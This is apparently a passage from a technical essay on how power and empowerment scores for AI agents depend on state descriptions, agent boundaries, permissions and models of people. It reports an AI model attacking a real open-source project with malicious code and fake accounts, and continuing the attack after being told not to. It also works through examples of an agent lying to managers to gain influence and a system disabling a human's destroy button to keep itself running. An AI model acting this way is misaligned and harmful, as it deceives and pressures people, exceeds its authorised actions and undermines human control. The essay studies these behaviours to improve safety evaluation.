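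Ofer answered by putting the robot in a box instead of destroying it. The robot could still choose its movements and the log could still record them, but nothing it did would affect anything outside the box.

Ofer also suggested giving more weight to reward functions that are simple to specify, since few of them depend on a long record of actions. Under that weighting, a log that forms a tiny part of the environment shouldn't change what most goals favour. Turner wasn't sure this would work, because many simple rules refer to past actions. By then the two agreed about how POWER behaves in the logged model, but they still disagreed about whether we can learn anything useful about goals by counting reward functions over that model's states.

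Turner's reply shows that adding a log need not change the result. But the reply requires someone to say which model is the original, and the larger model doesn't contain that information. In the shutdown example, each of the 20 end states leads only to itself, so their transitions give no reason to group 16 of them as "shutdown" and keep the other four separate. An analyst who groups them this way is relying on knowing what shutdown is and judging that the notes don't matter.

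### Logs in working software

Companies routinely keep audit logs, version histories and chat transcripts, so both sides can use real records as examples instead of hypothetical blogs. Whether Turner or Ofer is right about these records depends largely on how an agent loses its power.

If an operator kills the agent's process, the agent makes no more calls and its call log stops. Turner's objection then holds, because shutdown cuts off a branch of the tree. But suppose the operator revokes the agent's permissions and leaves the process running. The agent can still send requests, and although the server refuses them, many servers record refused requests. This is very close to Ofer's box. Like empowerment measured over transcripts, POWER measured over these logs would be the same with or without permissions, even though the operator had taken away all of the agent's access.

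Chat transcripts fall between these cases. Suppose a chatbot chooses among ten replies at each of five turns, and the customer's answers depend only on what the chatbot writes. One of the ten replies trips a filter that ends the chat. Tripping it at the first turn leads to a single end state, while any other first reply leaves 7,381 possible endings, so POWER correctly shows that the chatbot loses options by tripping the filter. But POWER is the same after each of the other nine replies, including one that persuades the customer to hand over a bank password.

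POWER also depends on how long a company keeps its logs. With a discount near 1, POWER depends on where the agent ends up permanently. If the company deletes log entries after ninety days, the different logs a killed agent could leave behind all eventually become the same empty log, so they no longer add to the number of end states. If the discount is low enough that rewards more than a few weeks away hardly count, the entries still affect POWER.

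Turner's proposal to carry over rewards that ignore the log also works less well for real logs than for Ofer's blog. Nobody reads the blog, so it's easy to agree that its contents don't matter. But a hospital records who opened which patient's file because somebody may need to read that record, and a goal such as "never open a file without a reason" depends on it. A version history can matter too, since it determines whether a user can recover yesterday's text. An analyst therefore has to decide, entry by entry, which differences the reward functions may depend on. For example, the number of saves in a version history might be irrelevant even if the text of the old versions matters.

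### Thorstad's Dreamland

Ofer's blog changes only the description of a world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gets a similar result by changing the world itself. Thorstad's example starts from a small environment that Turner and colleagues use, in which an agent can shut down, enter the left-hand room or enter the right-hand room. The right-hand room has two states in which the agent can settle. The left-hand room has one, plus a second that the agent can visit only every other step. With independent uniform rewards and a discount near 1, shutdown is best for about 24% of reward functions, the left-hand room for 29% and the right-hand room for 47%.

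Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Dreamland is best for about 76% of reward functions when it has ten states in which the agent can settle, and for 97% when it has a hundred.

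Turner's point about Pac-Man doesn't solve the problem here. The 5 googolplex game-over states didn't exist, but engineers could build Dreamland and give the agent an encoding that tells its states apart.

Thorstad argues that a defender of the theorems faces a dilemma. The defender could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. But then the danger that the theorems were meant to reveal would have an easy technical fix, and Thorstad (2024) had already argued, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that a serious threat must be one that people can't easily fix. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but thinks it abandons the style of argument behind the theorems. If an agent would treat a network of a hundred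 states much like a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it would avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents shutdown as a single state.

Thorstad makes the same point with lists of outcomes. In one example, a person can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping far more. Those two values can be assigned to the two outcomes in two ways, one of which favours robbery. Adding blackmail and murder gives four outcomes and 24 ways to assign their values, of which 18 favour one of the crimes. As Thorstad says, the longer list does little to make the person more likely to commit a crime. The three crimes could equally have been listed as one outcome, "harm her", and half of the assignments would still have favoured it.

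This seems right as a criticism of counting every state separately and equally. It is a weaker objection to the definition of POWER, which accepts any bounded distribution over reward functions. A defender can choose a distribution in which all the Dreamland states have nearly the same reward, and Dreamland's share then falls back to about 24%. Turner had already given this reply about the log in 2021.

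With that reply, the theorem loses its generality. Reassigning rewards state by state would usually give different Dreamland states different values, which the chosen distribution forbids, so the count of reassignments no longer applies as it stands. The defender can make it apply again by using a smaller model in which Dreamland is one state, but then a judgement about what agents value has determined the states. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this difficulty by noting that "most" in their theorems gives every reassignment the same weight, even though some may be much more likely in practice.

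Another option is to accept that Dreamland has high POWER. An agent there can choose among a hundred states, and if it had strong preferences about sheep, it could satisfy them. This keeps the definition and the theorems intact, but a high score would no longer be evidence that the agent can affect anyone else. An evaluator using the score as a warning would have to check separately what the states were.

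A defender could also follow Shimi and calculate POWER under several reasonable encodings. In the shutdown example, staying on scores 0.80, while shutting down scores 0.50 if shutdown is one state and 0.94 if the agent can choose among 16 shutdown states. The evaluator would at least learn that the ranking depends on whether the states record the closing note. Deciding which encodings are reasonable would still take judgement, and Shimi's two pressures leave room for disagreement, since recording one closing note neither makes a model unwieldy nor stops an agent from doing its job.

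The most cautious reply is to accept that some pairs of options can't be ranked by power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that any notion of power that is useful to pursue under a wide range of goals will leave an agent's options unranked in many situations. On that view, an evaluator could decline to say whether a hundred ways of counting sheep amount to more power than two places to stand in a room. This avoids a silly answer, but it would not give a number for each agent, which a regulator might need.

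## Are accounts, credentials and memory part of the agent or of its environment?

To list the states of an agent's surroundings, an analyst must decide where the agent ends. This is easy for Pac-Man, but a software agent may consist of a language model, a program that calls the model in a loop, a transcript, a notes file, some login tokens, a rented server and a few sub-agents that it starts to do part of the work. The analyst could draw the boundary after almost any of these items.

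Researchers draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as a model inside a persistent loop that accumulates state, which puts its memory inside the agent. *MalTool* (2026), on malicious tools, lists memory and user credentials among an agent system's lasting components. But *Planarian* (2026), on managing agents' state, counts local files and running processes as part of the environment. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats editing a shared memory buffer as an action on the environment, while *From Storage to Experience* (2026) places memory between the model's parameters and the environment. The choice of boundary can change a power score substantially, though it matters little for these papers' own topics.

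### Eight bits of notes

Suppose an agent can write any pattern of eight bits to its notes file in one action, and no other program reads the file. If the file is part of the environment, the agent can bring about 2⁸ = 256 outcomes, which gives it 8 bits of empowerment. If the file is part of the agent, writing to it changes nothing in the environment and adds no empowerment. With this file in its environment, the agent in the toy workspace would score 12 bits instead of 4, and two thirds of its score would come from its notes.

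The gain can be smaller if the agent has few steps. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes two ways to give a learning agent writable bits. One adds a separate action for each bit. If each of these actions flips its bit, an agent with eight bits can reach 9 patterns within one step (3.2 bits), 163 within four steps (7.3 bits) and all 256 within eight. The other lets every ordinary action also set all the bits, so the agent gains all 8 bits in one step without giving up an ordinary action.

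If the agent can always rewrite its notes, deleting a workspace file still has a relative reachability score of 0.5, because the notes multiply every count by 256. But with independent rewards and a discount near 1, the notes raise POWER from 0.94 to 0.9998, and a deletion lowers it by only 0.0002 instead of 0.05.

Counting patterns also doesn't show how memory helps an agent choose actions. *Learning Policies with External Memory* includes a task in which an agent shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and can't tell from its present observation which way to go. One bit of memory solves the problem. The agent sets the bit when it unloads, then keeps heading right until it reaches the loading point. The bit makes a better policy possible whether it is counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. The paper uses both boundaries, since the inner learner receives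 the bits as input but the "entire agent" includes them. *The act of remembering* (2020) uses only the boundary around the inner learner and calls everything outside it a "memory-augmented environment".

### Tokens, servers and sub-agents

An agent that acquires a login token may or may not count as the same agent afterwards. Suppose a token lets its holder set five on/off options in a single call, and an agent without the token can fetch it in one call. If the token is part of the environment, the agent scores 1 bit over one call, because it can fetch the token or not. Over two calls, it can reach 33 outcomes (no token, or the token and any of 32 settings), so it scores 5.04 bits.

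If the token is part of the agent, fetching it isn't an outcome, and the one-call score is 0. The two-call score depends on whether the analyst lets the agent acquire new parts. If so, it is 5 bits. If the analyst defines the agent as something without a token, it is 0, and the score gives no warning that the agent is one call away from controlling the options. (Song and colleagues could measure a jump at login because their states were web pages, which put the login in the environment.)

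If a rented server with an empty one-gigabyte disk counts as part of the environment, the disk could add 8 billion bits to the agent's score, given enough time to fill it. The disk adds nothing if the server counts as part of the agent, but the score for everything else could still rise because the agent might get more done in each minute.

Sub-agents work in much the same way. An agent that can start up to ten identical helpers can have any number from zero to ten. If the helpers count as part of the environment, these 11 options add about 3.5 bits to the agent's score, even if the helpers can do nothing that the agent couldn't do itself. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that helpers started by coding agents can have the same authority as those agents. The paper measured authority by checking which of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file, each configuration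 could bring about.

Their results also show that an agent's power depends heavily on whether a reviewer counts as part of it. In the coding tool Codex, the assistant and its reviewer together could bring about nearly all of the outcomes, whether or not approval was required. The assistant alone could bring about all of them when it had full access, but only about half when it needed approval.

### What moves with the boundary

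Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that the choice of boundary affects basic quantities in reinforcement learning. A game-playing program often shrinks the screen image before passing it to its neural network. An analyst can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, but the optimal policy and values can differ.

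An example adapted from Jiang's appendix shows that the difference matters for attainable utility. A request lands in queue A or queue B, and the agent succeeds if it then submits the matching form. The agent can raise the chance of queue A from 50% to 90% by preparing paperwork beforehand. A filter removes the queue's name before the text reaches the language model.

If the filter is part of the environment, the agent never learns which queue it is in. Its best policy is to prepare the paperwork and submit form A, which succeeds 90% of the time. If it does something that rules out preparation, its attainable utility falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the filter is part of the agent, the environment supplies the queue's name. The best policy in that model reads the name and always succeeds, even without preparation, so ruling out preparation doesn't lower attainable utility. The real software can't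 follow that policy, however.

Relative reachability and POWER also assume the best possible policy, so they can change in the same way. According to Jiang, the average return of a *fixed* policy, measured from the usual starting situations, doesn't depend on the boundary. An evaluator can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Effective empowerment can still change with the boundary, because the recorded starting state does.

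Jiang also considers an extreme boundary, with the computer's random number generator inside the environment's state. Each action then has only one possible outcome in a given state. The earlier agent, whose single attempt to send a message failed half the time, scored 0.32 bits. If the state includes the next random number, the agent scores 1 bit when the attempt will succeed and 0 bits when it won't, for an average of 0.5. The average is higher because the score is now calculated as if the agent knew how chance events would turn out when choosing its actions.

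*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that any measurement of agency, defined as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, is relative to a frame. A frame includes a boundary, a way to determine whether the system causes its own actions, a rule for what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper illustrates the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or as part of the world.

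They call the argument purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Jiang's examples supply some of the mathematics for the boundary. The parts about goals and adaptation matter less here, since an agent can have a high empowerment score without any goals.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good for a given purpose. A company that wants to know what an agent could still do after losing its tokens should put the tokens in the environment, so that it can model their loss. If it wants to know what a thief could do with a copy of the agent and its tokens, it should count the tokens as part of the agent. Abel and colleagues suggest usefulness as one possible principle for choosing a frame.

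### Owning bits and knowing enough to use them

*Prediction and Empowerment*, a working draft from May 2026, proposes dividing each interface, or "bridge", into an agent side and an environment side. For an API, the choice of call is on the agent side, while authorisation and rate limits are on the environment side. Something belongs to the agent only if the agent can reliably write to it and maintain it. The agent's parameters, its working memory and any external memory under its control qualify.

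Under this rule, the notes file is part of the agent. A login token would probably be split between the agent and the environment. The copy in the agent's memory would be part of the agent, but the server's record that the token is valid would be part of the environment, because the server can cancel the token without changing the agent's copy.

The draft also assumes a fixed total number of bits, divided between agent and environment. The toy workspace and the notes file together hold 4 + 8 = 12 bits, leaving aside anything already inside the agent. If the analyst reclassifies the file as part of the agent, only 4 bits remain outside, and the agent's empowerment over its environment can be at most 4 bits. An agent that absorbs more of its surroundings could therefore get a lower score, falling to 0 once nothing is left outside. An evaluator who wants to track an agent's power over time should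 keep the boundary fixed.

The draft also distinguishes between being able to reach a state and knowing enough to do so. An agent has "state-conditioned" authority if, for every starting state and every target, some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. It has "strong overwrite" authority if, for each target, a single sequence works from every starting state the agent considers possible.

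Suppose an account opens with a four-digit code, the agent doesn't know the code, and it has one try. If the model includes the code in the state and lets the policy depend on it, the policy can always type the right code, so the account is always reachable and the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. But an agent that has to guess succeeds one time in 10,000, and its empowerment is about 0.00005 bits. A reset button that opened the account whatever the code was would give the agent 1 bit even though it doesn't know the code.

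This is the same problem as in Turner and colleagues' lottery ticket example. It is common in software because passwords, record numbers and file names are part of the state, and the agent often doesn't know them. An agent can close the gap by learning the code or finding a reset button, so searching old messages for passwords could increase its usable power without changing anything in the environment.

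### Permissions as state

If permissions belong to the environment, a model has to record them somehow. The standard way comes from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their *access matrix* has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. (Subjects are also objects, so they get columns too.) Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files and gives another process, Joe, some rights to them:

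| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | none | none | own | own |
| Joe | none | none | execute | read |

A command changes the matrix by checking that certain rights are present and then performing a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In this example, the owner of a file can give or remove the rights to read, write and execute it. If nobody creates anything else, Sam controls 2 files × 2 processes × 3 rights = 12 yes-or-no facts and so has 12 bits of empowerment over the matrix. Joe has 0 bits. But any process may create a file and become its owner, so if the agents have unlimited steps and the system has unlimited space, neither score has an upper limit.

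Harrison and colleagues asked a reachability question about access matrices: can some sequence of commands enter a right in a cell that didn't contain it? They call this a "leak". They advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question, because a file's owner can usually leak rights to it on purpose.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, out of permissions. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape and owns the subject that stands for the next cell. The rights a subject has over itself encode the symbol in its cell and, for one subject, the machine's current state. Commands simulate the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right then leaks if and only if the machine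 reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a machine will reach it.

An algorithm does exist for some restricted systems:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | Not in general |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |

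Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems. The one-operation restriction is also unrealistic, as Harrison and colleagues admit, because a command couldn't both create a file and record its owner. But in the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which security is decidable in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of a computer security textbook.

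Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in the 1976 paper, though the results in the table stand. The original proof for one-operation systems ignored deletions. But under the 1976 definition, a subject that loses a right and then regains it has produced a leak, because the cell lacked that right just before it returned. Tripunitara and Li think it makes more sense to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it in the initial state. As with relative reachability, the answer depends on the baseline state.

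Despite the undecidability result, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, or to calculate empowerment in a finite model. A limit on steps, or on the number of accounts, makes it possible in principle to count the reachable states. This may be impractical, since even 100 users, 1,000 files and three rights give 2^300,000 possible settings for the users' rights to the files. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result for language models connected to general computers. No algorithm can predict in general whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete.

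### The account that can grant roles

Leaving permissions out of the state can make a powerful account look harmless. Suppose a payments system has ten on/off settings, and any account with the "editor" role can change all ten in one call. One account is an editor but can't grant roles. Another account, the role manager, isn't an editor, but in one call it can choose which of twelve accounts, including itself, have the editor role. The editor isn't one of the twelve. The table gives each account's empowerment when the other account does nothing.

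| What counts as an outcome | Calls | Editor | Role manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment settings | 1 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Payment settings | 2 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Payment settings and role table | 1 | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Payment settings and role table | 2 | 10 bits | 21 bits |

With one call, the role manager looks powerless if the state description omits the role table, and more powerful than the editor if the description includes the table. With two calls, the role manager can make itself an editor and then change the settings, so it matches the editor even when only the settings count as outcomes.

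This last result holds only if the model uses the role table to make its predictions. If the table is missing from the predictions too, the model can't represent the step in which the role manager becomes an editor. An analyst who assumed that the role manager's edits would always fail because they fail now would give it 0 bits at every horizon. If the role manager could grant the editor role only to other people, its influence over the payment settings would depend on what they did with that role.

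Even a complete table of current access can be too coarse. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which the same agents have the right to export some data. In one, a company has given the right to Agent 1, which has passed it on to Agent 2. In the other, the company has also given the right to Agent 2 directly. If the company revokes its grant to Agent 1, Agent 2 loses access in the first situation but keeps it in the second. A description that records only who has access therefore fails the condition for safe merging.

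Choi and colleagues calculate how many bits a model must record to get every later decision right. For one right and twelve accounts besides the company's own, 12 bits are enough if nobody can revoke anything. If accounts can revoke grants, and grants stay on file even when their issuer loses access, the model needs about 144 bits, one for each possible direct grant. An analyst who counted every combination of grants as a separate outcome would credit agents for changes that don't affect who has access, such as adding a second grant to an account that already had it. As with the rate limit, it makes sense to use the detailed record only for predictions.

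## How should other people appear in the state?

Much of a software agent's work is asking someone for an approval, a password or a payment, so it often has to act through other people, like a role manager that can promote only other accounts. An analyst who scores such an agent has to decide how to model the person it asks.

When an agent emails a manager, a *fixed-reply* model treats the manager as part of the transition rule, so each message gets each possible reply with a set probability. In a *memory* model, the state also includes facts about the manager, such as what they believe, how much they trust the agent and which promises they expect it to keep. In a *strategic* model, the manager has goals and adapts to the agent's behavior.

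### One message, two scores

Suppose the agent recommends either approving or rejecting an invoice, and the manager's decision matches the recommendation 90% of the time. If the sent message counts as part of the state, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment (the most information its actions can carry into a later state), because it fully controls what is in the sent folder. If only the decision counts, the score is lower:

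1 − [0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1)] = 0.53 bits

The bracketed quantity is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. Counting both the message and the decision gives 1 bit again, because the decision adds no information about the agent's choice beyond what the message provides.

The 1-bit score doesn't depend on the manager at all. Like the score for the scratch field that nobody reads, it also grows with the length of the text. Counting only the decision avoids both problems, but the resulting score measures influence rather than trust. A manager who did the opposite of what the agent recommended nine times in ten would also give it 0.53 bits, because the agent could usually get either decision by recommending the other.

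A state that includes only the company's database can miss the agent's influence on what people believe. Suppose nobody has vetted a supplier. The agent can admit this and argue that the order is too small to matter, or it can lie and say that the supplier passed. If the manager approves the order either way, the database is the same and the agent scores 0 bits. If the state also includes what the manager believes about the supplier, and the manager believes whatever the agent writes, the agent scores 1 bit. The difference can matter later if the same supplier sends a much larger bill and only a misled manager would approve it. Merging the two outcomes into one state, "order approved", therefore fails the condition for safe merging.

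### What the manager remembers

A fixed reply rate leaves out the trust an agent loses through earlier messages. Suppose the agent always knows whether an invoice is sound, and the manager finds out after each decision. After one false recommendation, the manager ignores the agent and in effect decides by tossing a coin.

Over two invoices, the fixed-reply model gives the agent 2 × 0.53 = 1.06 bits. In the memory model, the agent can get at most 0.83 bits, by being honest about the first invoice roughly 64% of the time. The agent's score for the next invoice in the memory model is 0.53 bits after an honest recommendation and 0 after a lie, while the fixed-reply model gives 0.53 in both cases.

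Estimating the reply rate from logs doesn't help if the logs mix people with different histories. If one manager follows the agent 90% of the time and another has stopped listening and agrees with it only by chance, the pooled rate is 70%. The agent then appears to have 0.12 bits of influence over each manager, when it has 0.53 bits over the first and none over the second. Benchmarks with simulated customers have a related problem if every conversation starts afresh, because lying to one customer can't make the next one more careful.

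The memory model has drawbacks too. Databases don't record what a manager believes, so somebody has to infer it from what the manager says and does. Beliefs can also clutter a state description, as modification times can. An agent that can make a manager believe or doubt each of ten trivial facts adds 10 bits to its score. Promises are easier to record, since an analyst can list each one as open, kept or broken, but most companies don't keep such a list.

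### A manager who thinks about the sender

The 0.53-bit figure assumes that the agent recommends approval and rejection equally often, whether or not the invoice is sound, because that mix carries the most information. A manager who knew that the agent worked this way would learn nothing about the invoices from its recommendations and would stop reading them, leaving the agent with no influence.

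Suppose instead that the manager keeps listening as long as the agent is honest at least 80% of the time. The agent then has the most influence if it lies about one invoice in five, which gives it 0.36 bits beyond what the facts already determine. An agent that never lied would score 0 bits, like the refund agent whose customers' receipts were on record. A high score therefore partly reflects how much deception the manager tolerates.

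The same people, messages and state description can still give a score of either 0.36 bits or zero. The score is zero if the manager expects noise and ignores every message. The agent then loses nothing by sending noise, and if it does, the manager's expectation is correct. A memory model avoids this problem when the manager reacts only to what they have already seen, but not when they reason about what the agent is likely to do next.

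### The maintainer in the July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

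AISI did not calculate a reachability or power score. The table's entries are inferences, based on the events described, about which state descriptions would have included the pressure on the maintainer as a change from the situation before the test.

| What the description records | During the pressure | After the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated network | same | same |
| The project's accepted code | same | same |
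| Public pages on the code-hosting site | changed | largely restored |
| What the maintainer believes | changed | still changed |
| The agent's transcript | changed | still changed |

A benchmark that compared only the accepted code at the end would give this agent the same result as one that had never contacted anybody. A state description that included the public pages would have covered the accounts and comments, but AISI and the site later removed what the agent had left behind, so relative reachability would show little or no lasting loss at that level. The maintainer, however, can't undo having dealt with the fake accounts, and may now be warier of genuine newcomers.

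A fixed-reply model would have missed the point of the pressure altogether. Suppose a stranger's code has a 1% chance of acceptance. An agent that can submit it or not has about 0.005 bits of empowerment over the project's code. If apparent support from other users raised the chance to 20%, the figure would be 0.11 bits, more than twenty times as high. The agent was trying to change the chance of acceptance, which the fixed-reply model treats as a constant. (These percentages are invented, and in the real case the attempt failed.)

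An agent's messages can also reach other agents. According to AISI, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. A model that treats each run as a separate world cannot represent these interactions between runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, their October 2026 report on the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often wrongly described the maintainer as a simulated character in the test. They replayed the situation with simulated replies and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. The more they added, the more often the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone real. Yet it continued the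 attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So a state description can include the right facts about a person even if the agent doesn't act on them. It also seems unwise for an evaluator to take the description from the agent's own account, because here that would have merged a real maintainer with a fictional one. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid reasoning of this kind can make misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch.

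Their follow-up evaluation used a description that would have included the pressure. It placed models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how far each model got through a series of stages, including creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer. An attempt therefore counted even if the reviewer turned it down. But somebody had to list the stages for this one type of attack, much as AppWorld's developers had to list the acceptable changes for each task.

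### Measuring the person's power instead

All of these scores describe the agent's power over people. An evaluator could also ask how much power the people have left. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for this and suggest that AI systems should try to increase it. A goal, in their framework, is a set of states that a person might want, such as all the states in which a particular invoice is paid. The measure is:

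W(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of V(s, g)²

V(s, g) is the probability that the person achieves goal g from state s, given how that person, other people and the AI system would behave. A person who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits. (Whether counting goals removes the dependence on states is a question for a later section.)

Squaring the probabilities penalises unreliability. If a person, rather than an agent, sends the recommendation in the earlier example, they can get either decision with probability 0.9, so their power is log₂(2 × 0.81) = 0.70 bits. If the manager ignores the recommendation and tosses a coin, their power is log₂(2 × 0.25) = −1 bit. Empowerment would be 0.53 bits in the first case and 0 bits in the second.

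The formula relies heavily on a *world model*, which describes which states exist, what everyone can do and what would follow. The world model must also include a theory of how people behave. In the 2025 version, a person acts partly out of habit and partly by choosing actions that seem likely to achieve their goal. They are more likely to choose better actions, but mistakes are always possible. They have fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and they plan as if the AI system will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out.

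Heitzig and Potham include that last assumption, which isn't meant to be realistic, to give the system a reason to make commitments, such as labelling a button and then always doing what the label says. To make this work, they treat situations with different histories of commitments as different states, much as a memory model would record promises.

Assuming that people make mistakes can reverse the ranking of two menus. Suppose each option on a menu achieves a different goal, and a person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. With 6 options, they succeed 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. Empowerment is higher for the longer menu (4.3 bits, versus 2.6 for the shorter one) because it assumes that people can use every option perfectly.

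*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from a list of axioms and drops the worst-case assumption. It accepts any given rule for how a person with a particular goal acts in each state. People in the model can't see the system's policy, so they don't respond to it, but they can respond to the effects of its past behaviour on the state. This is essentially a memory model of people who have goals. A system that misled someone could leave them in a state where they no longer used its help, which would lower their power if the world model included this effect.

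In one example, a person orders the system to do A or B but makes a mistake at each step 10% of the time. If the system obeys at once, the person's power is 0.67 bits. If it first asks for one confirmation, the person's power rises to 0.89 bits, even after a small discount for the delay. A second confirmation would lower it slightly.

In another example, a person has a pause button and a button that destroys the system, and the system can disable either. The system assumes that the person will press each button with a fixed probability whenever possible. In most cases, it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. In one numerical version, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press that button less than about one time in eleven. But people usually want to stop a system because of something it has done.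 With fixed probabilities, a press carries no information about whether the system's help is worth having, so the result may have little bearing on real off-switches.

Adding beliefs to the world model doesn't guarantee honesty either. Both papers acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them achieve their goals. For instance, two colleagues might each join a project only if the other does, and the system could tell each of them that the other has already agreed. Both would score higher despite having been misled. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others and what the system's own model predicts.

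The experimental evidence is thin. The 2025 paper reports an experiment on a small grid with one robot and one simulated person, where a locked door blocks the person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. It warns that errors in the world model, including a bad choice of its level of detail, could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave.

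### When one person's gain is another's loss

A system that raises one person's power can lower somebody else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this on grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with what the assistant was trained to do, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm.

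Yang and colleagues prefer empowerment to reachability for measuring harm to bystanders, and they illustrate why with an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Suppose a colleague could previously book the last room or leave it free, which gave the colleague 1 bit of empowerment. The assistant now takes over the bookings and gives the colleague the room on random days, whatever the colleague asks for. Both outcomes still occur, so the number of states the office can reach stays the same. But the colleague's requests no longer affect which outcome occurs, so the colleague's empowerment falls to 0.

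The people in these grids follow fixed policies, so they never adapt to the assistant. Real colleagues might complain or start booking rooms months ahead, so the measured losses could be too high or too low. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* lets every agent adapt. Each agent treats the others' actions as interference with its own, and the calculation looks for an equilibrium where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. When the other agents instead act altruistically towards one member, freedom of movement becomes concentrated in that member.

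Heitzig and Potham try to prevent such concentration by how they combine people's power. In the 2025 version, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−W), where W is their power in bits, so people with little power count for much more than people with a lot. With two people at 1 bit each, the total penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one falls to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1, so no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss.

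This barely protects a person's last choice between two options. If the other person rises to 10 bits, the total penalty is 1.001, only slightly worse than before. The system also favors better options without always taking the best one, so with the settings from the grid experiment, and assuming that either arrangement would last, it would choose the equal one only about 50.1% of the time. Changing the penalty to 2^(−2W) would raise this to about 98%. The experiment couldn't reveal the problem because it included only one person.

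## Is there a state description that does not depend on the agent?

An evaluator who compares agents with different tools would like a state description that favours none of them. Four candidates might work: the full physical state, which leaves nothing out; the smallest description that still predicts how the software responds; the definitions its designers wrote down; and a set of summaries that any observer would arrive at. Each reduces the number of choices the analyst has to make, but none removes them all.

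### The full physical state

If a model recorded everything, two situations would count as the same state only if every particle had the same position and velocity in both. Physicists call such a complete specification a *microstate*. In classical mechanics, the microstate of a closed system determines all its earlier and later microstates, so two different microstates can never develop into the same one.

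Under these laws, a microstate that includes the computer running the agent has only one possible future, so the agent has 0 bits of empowerment. To get any other score, the analyst has to treat the agent's actions as coming from outside the physical system. That means drawing a boundary around the agent, which brings back the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe.

Suppose an analyst describes a server's state by its exact physical microstate and compares two servers that start out identical. On one, the agent changes a customer's phone number and then changes it back. On the other, it does nothing. The database rows end up the same, but the extra calls have moved charges and warmed the chips. If both servers then go through exactly the same events, this difference never disappears, because different microstates never merge. The agent could remove it only by putting every disturbed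 particle back in place. Almost every sequence of actions therefore leads to a different microstate.

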